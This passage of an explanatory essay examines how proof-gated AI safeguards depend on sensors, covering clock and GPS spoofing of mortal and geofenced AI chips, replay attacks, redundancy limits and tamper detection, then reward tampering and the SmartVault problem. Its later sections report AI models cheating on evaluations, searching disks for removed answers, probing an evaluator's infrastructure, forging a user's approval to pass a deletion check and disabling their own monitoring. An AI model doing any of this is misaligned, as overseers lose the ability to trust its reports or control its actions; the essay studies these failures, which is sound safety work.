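Kim and colleagues also propose a defence, a monitor that can tell a real incident from a spoofed clock by how fast the electrical phase changes. In ten real incidents, the phase jumped within three cycles, whereas a spoofed clock takes days to produce a comparable change.

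These figures are reassuring for the warehouse vehicle. It moves only 1 mm in 500 microseconds, and a clock error growing at the rate in the grid experiment would take 300 days to reach 0.3 s. The experiment shows that a patient attacker can shift a clock unnoticed, but a device whose clock only has to be accurate to a few hundredths of a second has plenty of time to catch the drift.

A designer can also avoid comparing two clocks by having the checker send the sensor a random number. The sensor then takes a new reading and signs it together with that number. The reading can't be older than the number, so its age is at most the time since the checker sent the number. Signing the number also stops an attacker from replaying old data. Anyone who delays the messages makes the reading look older, which stops the vehicle. Only the checker's own clock still matters, and it measures just a fraction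 of a second, so even a very bad clock causes a limited error. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, mention a type of security chip whose owner can make its clock run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. With such a clock, a true age of 0.3 s could appear as 0.2 s, an error of about 0.2 m in the vehicle's position. That would use up a margin as large as the range sensor's, but a designer can allow for it.

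### An AI with an expiry date

A clock has to stay accurate for much longer in what Tegmark and Omohundro call "mortal AI", a program with a built-in date after which secure hardware refuses to run it. Engineers could prove that the hardware refuses whenever its clock shows a later date, but they would be assuming that the clock is right. Anyone who sets it back or slows it down keeps the AI running. The AI's owner may want this as much as the AI does, and may have physical access to the chip for years.

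Trusted time has been hard to provide on secure processors. Intel's SGX protects a region of the processor, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine, but Intel's function for supplying trusted time has been deprecated since 2020. Bettinger and colleagues rebuilt Triad, a protocol in which several enclaves keep time together with the help of a remote server. They found that an attacker who controlled one machine's operating system could make that machine's enclave clock run fast or slow. The error from a fast clock also spread to uncompromised machines, because each one adopts the latest time it receives from the others.

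A fast clock is safe for an expiry date, since the AI merely stops early, but it would be dangerous for a rule that makes a device *wait* before acting. A slow clock extends the permit. At 32.5 per cent slow, a 30-day permit lasts 44 days, and the protocol's design doesn't limit the attacker to that figure. *TriHaRd* (2025) presents a sturdier protocol and tests it with one malicious machine out of three. Some newer processors from Intel and AMD protect their time counters even against the software that manages the whole machine, but no software can rule out physical interference. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of digital clocks, describes how an insider could use a laser to change the frequency of a clock's quartz crystal and leave no digital trace.

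An expiry date doesn't need a precise clock. Nasrullah and Anwar note that a cheap quartz clock without outside correction can drift by several minutes a day. At five minutes a day, it is wrong by about 30 hours after a year, which hardly matters for a permit that lasts a year. A sealed clock with its own battery would do, if the chip cannot run once the battery has failed. Mortal AI is thus a fairly credible safeguard against an AI that has only software access, but much less credible against an owner with a laboratory.

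It may be better not to rely on the date. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. If the tokens expire after a short time, as in their "kill switch", the chip depends on a clock again. Each token could instead allow a fixed number of operations, which the chip can count without knowing the date. That limits how much the AI computes, but the AI could save its tokens and use them years later.

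### Sequences in which every step passes

A checker that evaluates each action separately can approve every step in a sequence that causes an accident. Suppose a storage platform can carry 2,000 kg, and the specification's only rule is that no pallet may weigh more than 500 kg. An AI that places five 450 kg pallets there obeys the rule each time but overloads the platform with 2,250 kg.

The standard remedy is an *inductive invariant*, a property that every approved action preserves. Here it would be that the platform carries at most 2,000 kg. If the load starts within this limit, and the checker approves a pallet only when the load will stay within it, then the load never exceeds the limit, however many pallets the AI adds and in whatever order. The checker therefore refuses the fifth pallet.

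Mitsch and colleagues use such an invariant for robots among stationary obstacles, requiring that the distance to the nearest obstacle always exceed the braking distance. Braking preserves this property. For example, a vehicle that needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s has travelled 0.75 m by the time it slows to 1 m/s, and it can stop in the remaining 0.25 m. The robot may accelerate only if the property will still hold after the longest possible delay. A weaker rule that only forbade a collision before the next reading would let the warehouse vehicle continue at 2 m/s with a pallet 0.3 m ahead, when no later command could prevent the crash. Any method that verifies only a short stretch of time has to guard against this.

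An invariant does not protect against changes that no checker has approved, such as boxes that workers carry onto the platform by hand. It can also fail when there are several checkers. If the platform already holds 1,350 kg and two vehicles request approval at the same moment, both checkers may read the same total and each approve another 450 kg. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The operator can prevent it with a single shared record that adds a pallet's weight when the pallet is approved, not when it arrives.

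The invariant must also imply what people care about. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues first prove that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. They acknowledge that this proof still allows the robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", for example in front of a forklift too close to stop. An AI could reach such a place through a series of approved moves. Their stricter version requires the robot to leave enough room for the other vehicle to stop. For a forklift that travels at 3 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a driver who reacts within a second, that is 5.25 m. The guarantee then depends on the driver trying to brake.

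An invariant that protects the sensing premise itself is harder to find. When the AI puts down a pallet with a mirror-like panel, the platform is no heavier and the vehicle is no closer to anything, so both invariants still hold, but the next reading may be wrong. An invariant that prevented this would have to be that nothing in the aisle makes the sensor err by more than 0.2 m, and the checker would need a way to tell whether a new pallet keeps this true. An operator who has tested every type of pallet with the sensor could give the checker a list of permitted types and positions. Without such a list, the AI can place the pallet and then drive toward it, and the checker will approve both actions.

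## Interfering with sensors and their signals, and how far redundancy helps

A list of permitted pallets can keep misleading objects out of the aisle, but the checker still has to trust whatever number arrives from the sensor. An attacker who can't rearrange the scene may be able to interfere with the sensing channel instead, and can do so at any of these points:

| Where | What changes | Example | Does a signature on the reading expose it? |
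|---|---|---|---|
| The signal on its way to the sensor | What the sensor receives | Counterfeit satellite signals | No |
| The sensor's electronics | How the sensor turns the signal into a number | A laser that alters the frequency of a clock's quartz crystal | No |
| The data link to the checker | The number, after the sensor has produced it | A recording of old readings | Yes, if the signature also covers a fresh random number |

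A sensor can sign a reading only after producing it, so the signature doesn't protect against earlier tampering. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes the same limit for a related technique, in which the sender adds a hidden mark to each reading and the receiver removes it. The technique may fail if an attacker can reach the signal before the sender adds the mark.

The best-known attack on the path from sensors to operators is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts that the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values before each attack, then played them in a loop to the alarm software and the control room while it damaged the centrifuges. Checking that readings were signed and recent would have exposed the loop, unless the worm could also reach the software that checked the signatures.

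Cryptography also does little against insiders, such as an AI that runs a warehouse. In Queensland in 2000, a former employee of a sewage company used the control system to release a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. A signature check would have accepted the commands as genuine.

### A chip that trusts a satellite signal

Tegmark and Omohundro propose "geofenced AI", a secure chip with a GPS module and built-in rules about where it may operate. They write that this "could provably guarantee non-proliferation". Engineers could prove that the chip refuses to run whenever the module reports a position outside the permitted area. But the guarantee also depends on the module reporting the chip's real position. This is the sensing premise again, and there is now a lot of evidence about how well it holds for GPS.

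A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the civilian ones typically carry no authentication. A nearby transmitter can therefore *spoof* the receiver by overpowering the real signals with counterfeit ones. The receiver still does the calculation correctly but gets a false position.

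Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) measured how common GPS spoofing is at sea in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. Large ships continually broadcast their GPS positions, and the team examined those of more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks from late November 2024. They flagged ships that appeared to cross land, exceed 60 knots or stray more than 5 km from their predicted path. They then looked for places where many ships did this at once and found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which show strong evidence of spoofing. In one of these, in the Red Sea, the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Reports attribute the accident to spoofing, and the team found the same pattern at that location in data from five months earlier. According to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026),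 spoofing has also been blamed for collisions and fires.

Ship data can't always distinguish spoofing from data errors. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) found recurrent patterns consistent with large-scale spoofing in the Baltic and elsewhere, but its method also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be errors in the data. Still, the general finding that large-scale spoofing occurs is hard to doubt. Such spoofing shifts the reported position of every ship in range, so most of the affected ships were presumably not the intended targets.

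A geofenced chip would be easier to spoof than a ship. Spoofing a ship is noticeable because its reported position jumps several kilometres or passes through a city, whereas a chip in a rack doesn't move. If the counterfeit signal is already present when the module first switches on, the module reports the same permitted location for as long as the signal lasts. Raymaker and colleagues' method would miss this because it discards vessels that stay within half a kilometre and looks for many victims at once. A ship's captain also wants to know the true position, while the owner of a smuggled chip wants the module to report a false one and controls the building, the antenna and its cable.

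Authenticated satellite signals would be harder to forge. But a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, so an attacker could still falsify the position by relaying genuine signals late, with their signatures intact.

An AI running on the chip with only software access would find it hard to transmit a false satellite signal, so geofencing might restrain it quite well. But geofencing might still fail against smugglers, the main people a non-proliferation rule is meant to stop.

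### False readings that fit the model exactly

A monitor can detect false readings only if no normal situation would produce them. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) states this precisely for linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes add up, and assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system.

A static monitor compares readings taken at the same instant, so an attacker can defeat it with any set of readings that some possible state would produce. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the state changes, which makes the attack much harder because the false readings must stay consistent with that model at every moment. If the attacker alters only the sensors, the error must change over time as the system itself would if left alone.

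In the warehouse, that condition is easy to meet. While the pallet stands still, the model is

next distance = current distance − speed × time

A constant error of 0.6 m cancels out of this equation, so a monitor that looks for jumps misses it. The readings are identical to those of an accurate sensor approaching a pallet 0.6 m farther away. A monitor that has only these readings and the vehicle's commands cannot distinguish the two situations, whatever software it runs. It must either allow both approaches or stop the vehicle in both, including the safe one. The same holds for a stationary chip with a steady false position.

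An error that starts halfway through the approach violates the model, but if it grows gradually, normal measurement error partly hides it. If the error grows by 1 cm per reading and the sensor is otherwise accurate, the monitor could not confirm the violation during the first 40 readings, because two readings without the added error can disagree with the model by up to a combined 0.4 m.

An attacker who can also act on the physical system has more options. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an attack on a model of a municipal water network that steals water from a reservoir and alters the measurements to hide the loss. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the pipes and pumps, so assuming an all-knowing attacker, as they do, is pessimistic for a complicated plant. It isn't pessimistic for the warehouse, where an attacker can introduce a constant error while knowing almost nothing about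 the vehicle.

### What a secret test signal reveals

Stuxnet's loop is a *replay attack*. Sinopoli, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, compares this kind of attack to intruders playing back old security video while they work. A replay of normal operation can go undetected as long as nothing in the plant is supposed to change. The standard defence is for the device to add small, secret, random variations to its own commands and check that the readings respond. Satchidanandan and Kumar call this *watermarking*.

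Suppose the warehouse vehicle briefly halves its speed at random moments. If it travels at 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s for one second, the true distance falls by 1 m. Each of the two readings may be off by up to 0.2 m, so the reported distance should fall by between 0.6 m and 1.4 m. In a recording of an earlier approach at full speed, the reported distance would fall by between 1.6 m and 2.4 m in one second. The ranges don't overlap, so one such test exposes the recording.

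Each test delays the vehicle by about half a second. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, describe the general trade-off between control performance and the chance of detecting an attack. Smaller changes in speed would cause less delay but would have to be repeated more times to stand out from the sensor's error. In a proof-gated device, the motor controller would have to add these changes after the check, without revealing them to the AI, and the safety proof would have to cover every change the controller might make.

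In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues recommend active tests because an adversary who has a model of the system and access to some of its inputs and outputs can defeat passive monitoring. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under certain conditions, honest actuators can use such tests to limit malicious sensors to adding distortion whose average power is zero if they are to avoid exposure, even when every sensor is malicious and they all collude. Their proof applies to a linear plant whose equations are known and whose data link is already secure.

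This can be right even though Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a secret test signal makes no difference to whether undetectable attacks exist. In the warehouse, suppose the readings are 0.6 m too high and the vehicle halves its speed for a second. The true and reported distances both fall by 1 m, so the test detects nothing wrong. Satchidanandan and Kumar's limit applies to departures from the system's equation of motion, averaged over a long time, and a constant error departs from that equation only once, when it begins. The effect of a single departure fades in a plant that settles back to a fixed state, but a vehicle's distance from a pallet doesn't settle back, so the error stays.

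A secret signal can therefore show that the readings respond to the vehicle's actual motion, but not that they started from the right distance. It defends well against recordings and against an attacker who has to invent readings without access to the real ones. It doesn't protect against a steady error added to genuine readings, which is what a mirror produces.

### How many sensors can be wrong

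The obvious way to detect a steady error is to add sensors that don't share it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how far this can go. A linear system has p sensors. An attacker controls up to q of them and can make them report anything at all, and the device doesn't know which ones they are. The device can recover the true state from T rounds of readings exactly when, for every nonzero z,

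|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible states, the matrix A describes how the state changes in one step, and C describes what the sensors report. Each "supp" lists the sensors on which the difference shows up. The condition requires that any two different states eventually give different readings on more than 2q sensors. There are only p sensors, so q must be less than half of p.

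To see why half is the limit, suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors, split into groups A and B of q each. If the first state is true, the attacker can make group A report what it would in the second. If the second state is true, the attacker can make group B report what it would in the first. The device receives identical readings in both cases, so it cannot determine which state is true.

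Take five range sensors that all measure the distance to the pallet, which stands at 1.2 m, and ignore their ordinary errors for now.

- With two corrupted sensors, the device might receive 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.8 m. If it knows that at most two are corrupted, the distance must be 1.2 m, because 1.8 m would mean that three were.
- With three corrupted sensors, it might receive 1.2, 1.2, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8 m. A pallet at 1.8 m and two corrupted sensors would give the same readings. A device that looks for the explanation with the fewest corrupted sensors would conclude that the distance is 1.8 m, and drive on.

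This still works when the sensors have ordinary errors of up to 0.2 m. The device can sort the five readings and use the middle one. If at most two sensors are corrupted, at least one uncorrupted reading is no higher than the middle one and at least one is no lower, so the middle reading is also within 0.2 m of the true value. The proof can keep its old margin, and its sensing premise improves from "this sensor is right" to "at least three of these five sensors are right".

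Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems with five sensors can tolerate two corrupted ones. "Almost all" means roughly that a system with randomly chosen numbers would qualify with certainty, but engineers don't choose their numbers at random. Suppose three of the vehicle's five sensors measure its distance from the pallet and the other two measure wheel speed. Two situations with the same speed but different distances then differ only on the three distance sensors. To tolerate q corrupted sensors, the vehicle needs any two situations to differ on more than 2q sensors, so it can tolerate only one.

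The result also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. This fits someone who has broken into the sensors better than it fits an AI that can mislead one sensor now and another a second later. It is also hard in general to work out how many attacks a given system can tolerate. The straightforward method may have to examine every subset of the sensors, which is 32 subsets for five sensors and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

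The limit of one half applies to recovering the true state, which a vehicle may not need to do. Only an overestimate of the distance is dangerous, and stopping is safe, so the checker can use the shortest of the five readings. Even if four sensors are corrupted, the shortest reading is at most 0.2 m above the true distance, and the checker will never release a command that the uncorrupted sensor's reading would rule out. However, an attacker who controls a single sensor can stop the vehicle at any time.

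An aircraft doesn't have this option, because it can't stop in mid-air. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a controller can keep a system stable despite attacks on its sensors, the system's true state can also be recovered despite those attacks. The limit of one half is therefore hard to avoid for a device that has to keep operating.

### One act that misleads several sensors

These theorems take the number of corrupted sensors as given. Engineers usually justify a number like "at most two" by arguing that failures are rare and that several at once are much rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². With n = 1,000, two sensors would fail together in at most one in a million cases. They suggest this could apply to a self-driving car that detects objects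 separately with laser, camera and radar.

The rule is correct, and almost everything depends on the word "independent". Suppose a share s of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a power fault or a bug in software that they share. The chance that both fail is then roughly

s/n + ((1 − s)/n)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million cases (n = 1,000) |
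|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

If one sensor failure in a hundred has a common cause, joint failure is eleven times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. Adding a third sensor would reduce the probability of joint failure to one in a billion if failures were independent, but it stays at about ten in a million if the common cause disables all three.

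Even this table is too optimistic when there is an adversary, for the same reason that a single sensor's average error rate is. If the AI has found one act that misleads both sensors, it can make them fail together whenever it chooses, even if they have failed only independently in ten years of normal use.

The ships are a large-scale example. A single transmitter shifts the reported positions of all the ships in its range, so a captain who compared positions with a neighbouring ship might find they agreed. A second GPS receiver on the same ship would give the same false position as the first. RNTF reports that the British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, a navigation system with transmitters on the ground, as an additional source of position data for commercial ships. A spoofer would then have to fake two quite different kinds of signal and keep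 them consistent.

Using different sensing technologies isn't always enough, because a smooth metal panel set at an angle reflects laser light, radar and ultrasound in much the same direction. A camera on the warehouse ceiling would probably add more protection than a second forward-facing sensor, since an arrangement that misleads the vehicle from the front may look ordinary from above. A designer should therefore count the separate acts an attack would need and ask which of them the AI could carry out. If one panel can mislead three of the five sensors, the vehicle is past the limit in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem.

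Tegmark and Omohundro cite John von Neumann's lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which assume that parts fail at random, and ask for that work to be extended to adversarial attacks. A decade earlier, Fawzi and colleagues had developed a good part of the formal framework for sensor reliability that Tegmark and Omohundro call for, but it can't give us a reason to believe that an attacker will mislead only two sensors out of five.

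### Sealed hardware and erased keys

The "provably valid sensor" that Tegmark and Omohundro hope for could mean several things. Engineers could usefully prove that a sensor's software computes distance correctly from the timing of the pulse, that the sensor signs each result, and that the middle of five readings is right if at least three are. But they couldn't prove that a reading matches the scene, however much they improved the sensor, because the signal can be misleading before it arrives.

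One proposed defense against interference with the electronics is tamper detection. A device might monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would specify when it must warn the rest of the network and when it must delete sensitive data. The proposal aims for proofs that the device detects every physically possible attack.

Such a proof would depend on the tamper sensors, so it would still need the sensing premise. That premise is more believable inside a sealed case, because the case contains no pallets, the AI doesn't choose what goes into it, and the designer knows what normal conditions look like. But tamper sensors can't detect a counterfeit satellite signal, which comes in through the antenna just as a real one does and leaves the case intact. They also can't detect a flaw that was there before the case was sealed. Tegmark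 and Omohundro mention a malicious chip design in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a back door. They propose protected manufacturing, records of where each part came from, and hardware that inspectors can easily examine.

When the device detects tampering, it erases its cryptographic keys (*zeroisation*). Without its key, a sensor can't sign readings, so the checker rejects whatever it sends and the vehicle stops. The attacker gets a broken sensor instead of one that the checker still trusts. For dangerous materials, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a physical equivalent that destroys the chemicals or organisms if someone breaks in.

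An attacker can trigger erasure on purpose to disable the device, and false alarms can trigger it by accident. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and each averages one false alarm per century, the operator loses about a thousand chips a year, or nearly three a day. Less sensitive detectors would reduce that loss but miss more attacks. For devices that have to keep running, such as an aircraft's sensors, a sudden shutdown may be as dangerous as a false reading.

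Erasure makes possible a better test of a geofenced chip's location, one that doesn't rely on satellite signals. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. The test isn't precise enough to tell two sides of a border apart, though it could easily distinguish Texas from Shanghai. It assumes that the key is still inside the chip. If somebody extracts the key, a small device in Texas can answer for a chip in Shanghai. Erasing the key on tampering is meant to prevent this.

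Parts of this hardware existed when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, and they point to the secure enclaves in Apple's products and Intel's processors and to groups that were developing tamperproof chips. US lawmakers have since proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported AI chips through facility inspections, company statements of their location, or pings to the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia is a member, but a congressman who cosponsors the bill says its representatives told him privately, with nothing in writing, that they could track the chips.

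In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would require only techniques that are feasible at enactment. Any one of the listed mechanisms, such as periodic inspections, would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move the chips before the inspectors arrive. An inspection is a kind of sensor reading, and an owner who expects one could manipulate its input.

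## Whether an AI would look for such an opening

An AI could mislead a sensor without intending to deceive anyone, unlike an owner who moves chips before an inspection. It only has to search for actions that the checker will approve, in a setting where the sensor misreads some scenes in ways that make approval easier.

### Approval as the target

Suppose the operator trains the warehouse AI by giving it one point for each approved command that advances a delivery. The vehicle has to drive a little further down the aisle and turn off before it reaches a pallet 1.2 m away. With an accurate reading, the checker rejects the command because the turning might be blocked, and the AI has to take a detour, which earns nothing. With a mirror-like panel at the right angle, the sensor reports 1.8 m, the checker approves the command, and the AI gets its point. Once in 200 times, say, something blocks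 the turning and the vehicle hits the pallet.

If the penalty for a crash is 100 points, the misread scene still earns an average of 0.5 points more than the detour (1 − 100/200 = 0.5). A search for the highest score will therefore choose it, even though crashing is not its goal. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the misread scene earns an average of 4 points less than the detour (1 − 1,000/200 = −4). But the penalty only works if somebody records the crashes and the AI experiences enough of them in training to learn the risk.

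The AI gains from a misreading only when an accurate reading would lead to a refusal, and those are the cases where the vehicle may be unable to stop. Some refusals are overcautious, so some of the misreadings it finds will be harmless. Still, a search for approvals finds dangerous errors much more often than chance would.

The AI doesn't need to understand a trick to learn it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human observer. Simple algorithms found such tricks more or less by accident, and training reinforced the tricks because they scored well.

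An AI seeking approvals would use the panel every day, so a supervisor could notice near-misses and a suspiciously high approval rate. An AI trying to cause a collision might use the panel only once, when somebody was in the way, and give no earlier sign.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains the best-known thought experiment about this problem. In it, a diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. People can watch the diamond on camera, but they can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so they build an AI to do it. A predictor uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predictions look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgement. The AI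 then searches for the sequence of actions with the best-looking prediction and carries it out.

A sequence of actions that keeps thieves out leads to footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. A search that ranks action sequences by their footage will select tampering if tampering produces good footage more reliably than protecting the diamond does.

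Christiano and colleagues think more cameras would be sensible but don't want to rely on them. Extra cameras may fail against a sufficiently complicated plan, and the researchers consider it needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. In a proof-gated device, the checker replaces the human judges, and it also depends on sensors.

Their preferred remedy is to ask the AI. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after tampering must somehow represent the tampering. Similarly, a warehouse AI that can predict a reading of 1.8 m from a pallet at 1.2 m has the true distance somewhere in its calculations. Researchers could train another component, a *reporter*, to extract such facts. But they can label training examples only where they know what happened. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor represents gives the same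 answers as one that states what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when the answer matters. A later note, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returns to the difficulty of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

A working reporter would be very useful to a warehouse operator, but the operator would then depend on facts extracted from the AI. Proof-gated action was attractive because nobody had to trust the AI at all.

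### A causal diagram of the incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) specifies when an agent has a reason to alter its own measurements. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. In the paper's diagrams, each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward.

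For the warehouse, the diagram looks like this:

```
placement --> true distance --> reading --> approval --> reward
    |                              ^
    +--------> sensor error -------+
```

The AI decides where to place a pallet. On the upper path, it does its job and puts the pallet out of the way, so the sensor correctly reports a long distance ahead and the checker approves the next command. On the lower path, the AI places the pallet so that the sensor misreads the pallet, and the checker also approves the next command.

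Everitt and colleagues write the reading as O(S; Θ), where S is the part of the physical state that matters for the task and Θ describes how readings depend on S. An agent tampers if it pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended, which for the warehouse sensor means an error of more than 0.2 m. By this definition, putting a picture in front of a camera is tampering, even though the camera accurately records what is in front of it. So is putting a mirror in front of a range sensor.

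The lower path shows only that tampering may benefit the AI. Whether it does depends on the numbers, and if no available pallet changes the sensor's error, the AI gains nothing by tampering. A missing path is much more informative, because it rules out the incentive to tamper however capable the AI is.

A designer can remove the AI's incentive to cause sensor errors by having the sensor take its reading before the AI makes any decision, and by rewarding the AI in training only for approval of its current command. The command may affect the next reading, but the AI's reward doesn't depend on that reading. An AI rewarded for a whole shift's approvals would still have the incentive, because errors in later readings could win it more approvals. Rewarding only the current command also gives the AI no reason to leave the aisle tidy for later, and the incentive to cause errors returns if the AI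 can choose when the sensor takes its reading.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that if an agent acts on the same observations that determine its reward, it has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act well. It loses that reason when the reward depends on separate observations. A designer may have good security reasons to give the checker its own sealed range sensor, but the AI could then manipulate that sensor's input while steering by its own cameras.

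One of their remedies is to base the reward on the agent's *belief* about the state. If the AI believes that the pallet is at 1.2 m, it gets no reward for a false reading of 1.8 m. This requires the reward program to interpret the AI's beliefs correctly, which is close to the unsolved SmartVault problem. The analysis also assumes an agent that maximises its reward, so it gives no assurance about an AI that learned some other goal in training.

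### What models do when the score is easier than the task

Coding tasks are a reasonable parallel. They usually come with hidden tests, which serve as the sensor. A model can pass by writing correct code, or by getting access to the tests or the answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models take such shortcuts in cybersecurity tests that require them to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that read each run and flagged actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are lower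 bounds, because the monitor may have missed cases. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests.

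Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for answers that had been removed in advance. The agents worked on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task, no network access and a project history stripped of every later change. Nearly every model searched for the official fix, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's history, then its raw storage and then the rest of the disk, and some continued after recognising that they were in a test. Gui chose tasks difficult enough to provoke this behaviour, so the study is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary work. Such searches were rare on easy problems.

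Widening the sensor's error margin for safety also makes the checker refuse more often, and refusals are what lead coding models to start looking for workarounds. A wide margin may still be worth having, but it could make the AI more likely to try to exploit the sensor's remaining weaknesses.

Training can also directly produce the preference for the measure. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 beliefs about what its users wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then made the two conflict. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose what the grading program rewarded over what its users wanted.

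Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the case most like a misled checker. During internal use at Anthropic, a check blocked a deletion until the user had explicitly approved it. Fable 5.1 satisfied the check by inventing a quotation from the user, so the check worked as designed but on false evidence. Signed messages would have exposed this forgery. Anthropic's monitoring found such circumventions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it examined. They were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

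### From files to physical sensors

There appears to be no documented case of an AI manipulating a physical sensor's input to get an action approved. The evidence comes from software. The claw was simulated, and Everitt and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived is hypothetical. Rogero mentions models that were supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but instead learned to recognise hospitals with many cases. The X-rays were of real patients, but the models did not alter them.

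The software results make it likely that a capable AI trained on approvals would use a misread scene if it came across one, but they are much weaker evidence that it would come across one. A coding agent can try another command in a second, and its training has probably included plenty of leaked answers. A warehouse AI would have to learn about misreadings from slow physical trials or from a simulator whose flaws the real sensor may not share. However, the mirror position that Nagata and colleagues found in simulation did mislead a real sensor, and a general-purpose model might use optics to work out a mirror's effect without trial and error.

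Failed attempts to fool a sensor would be hard to notice. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating by o3 that began with runs that had unusually high scores. METR then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those runs had turned up cheating, and found far more attempts, many of which had failed. A coding agent leaves a record of its commands that can be checked for failed attempts, but a pallet that almost fools a sensor looks like any other pallet.

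### Better training and falling rates

Developers can train models not to behave this way, and some of the results are encouraging. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploit rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. Rates have also fallen between generations on tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's results, gives these figures for two models:

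| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, no instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, with an instruction | 31.6% | 3.8% |

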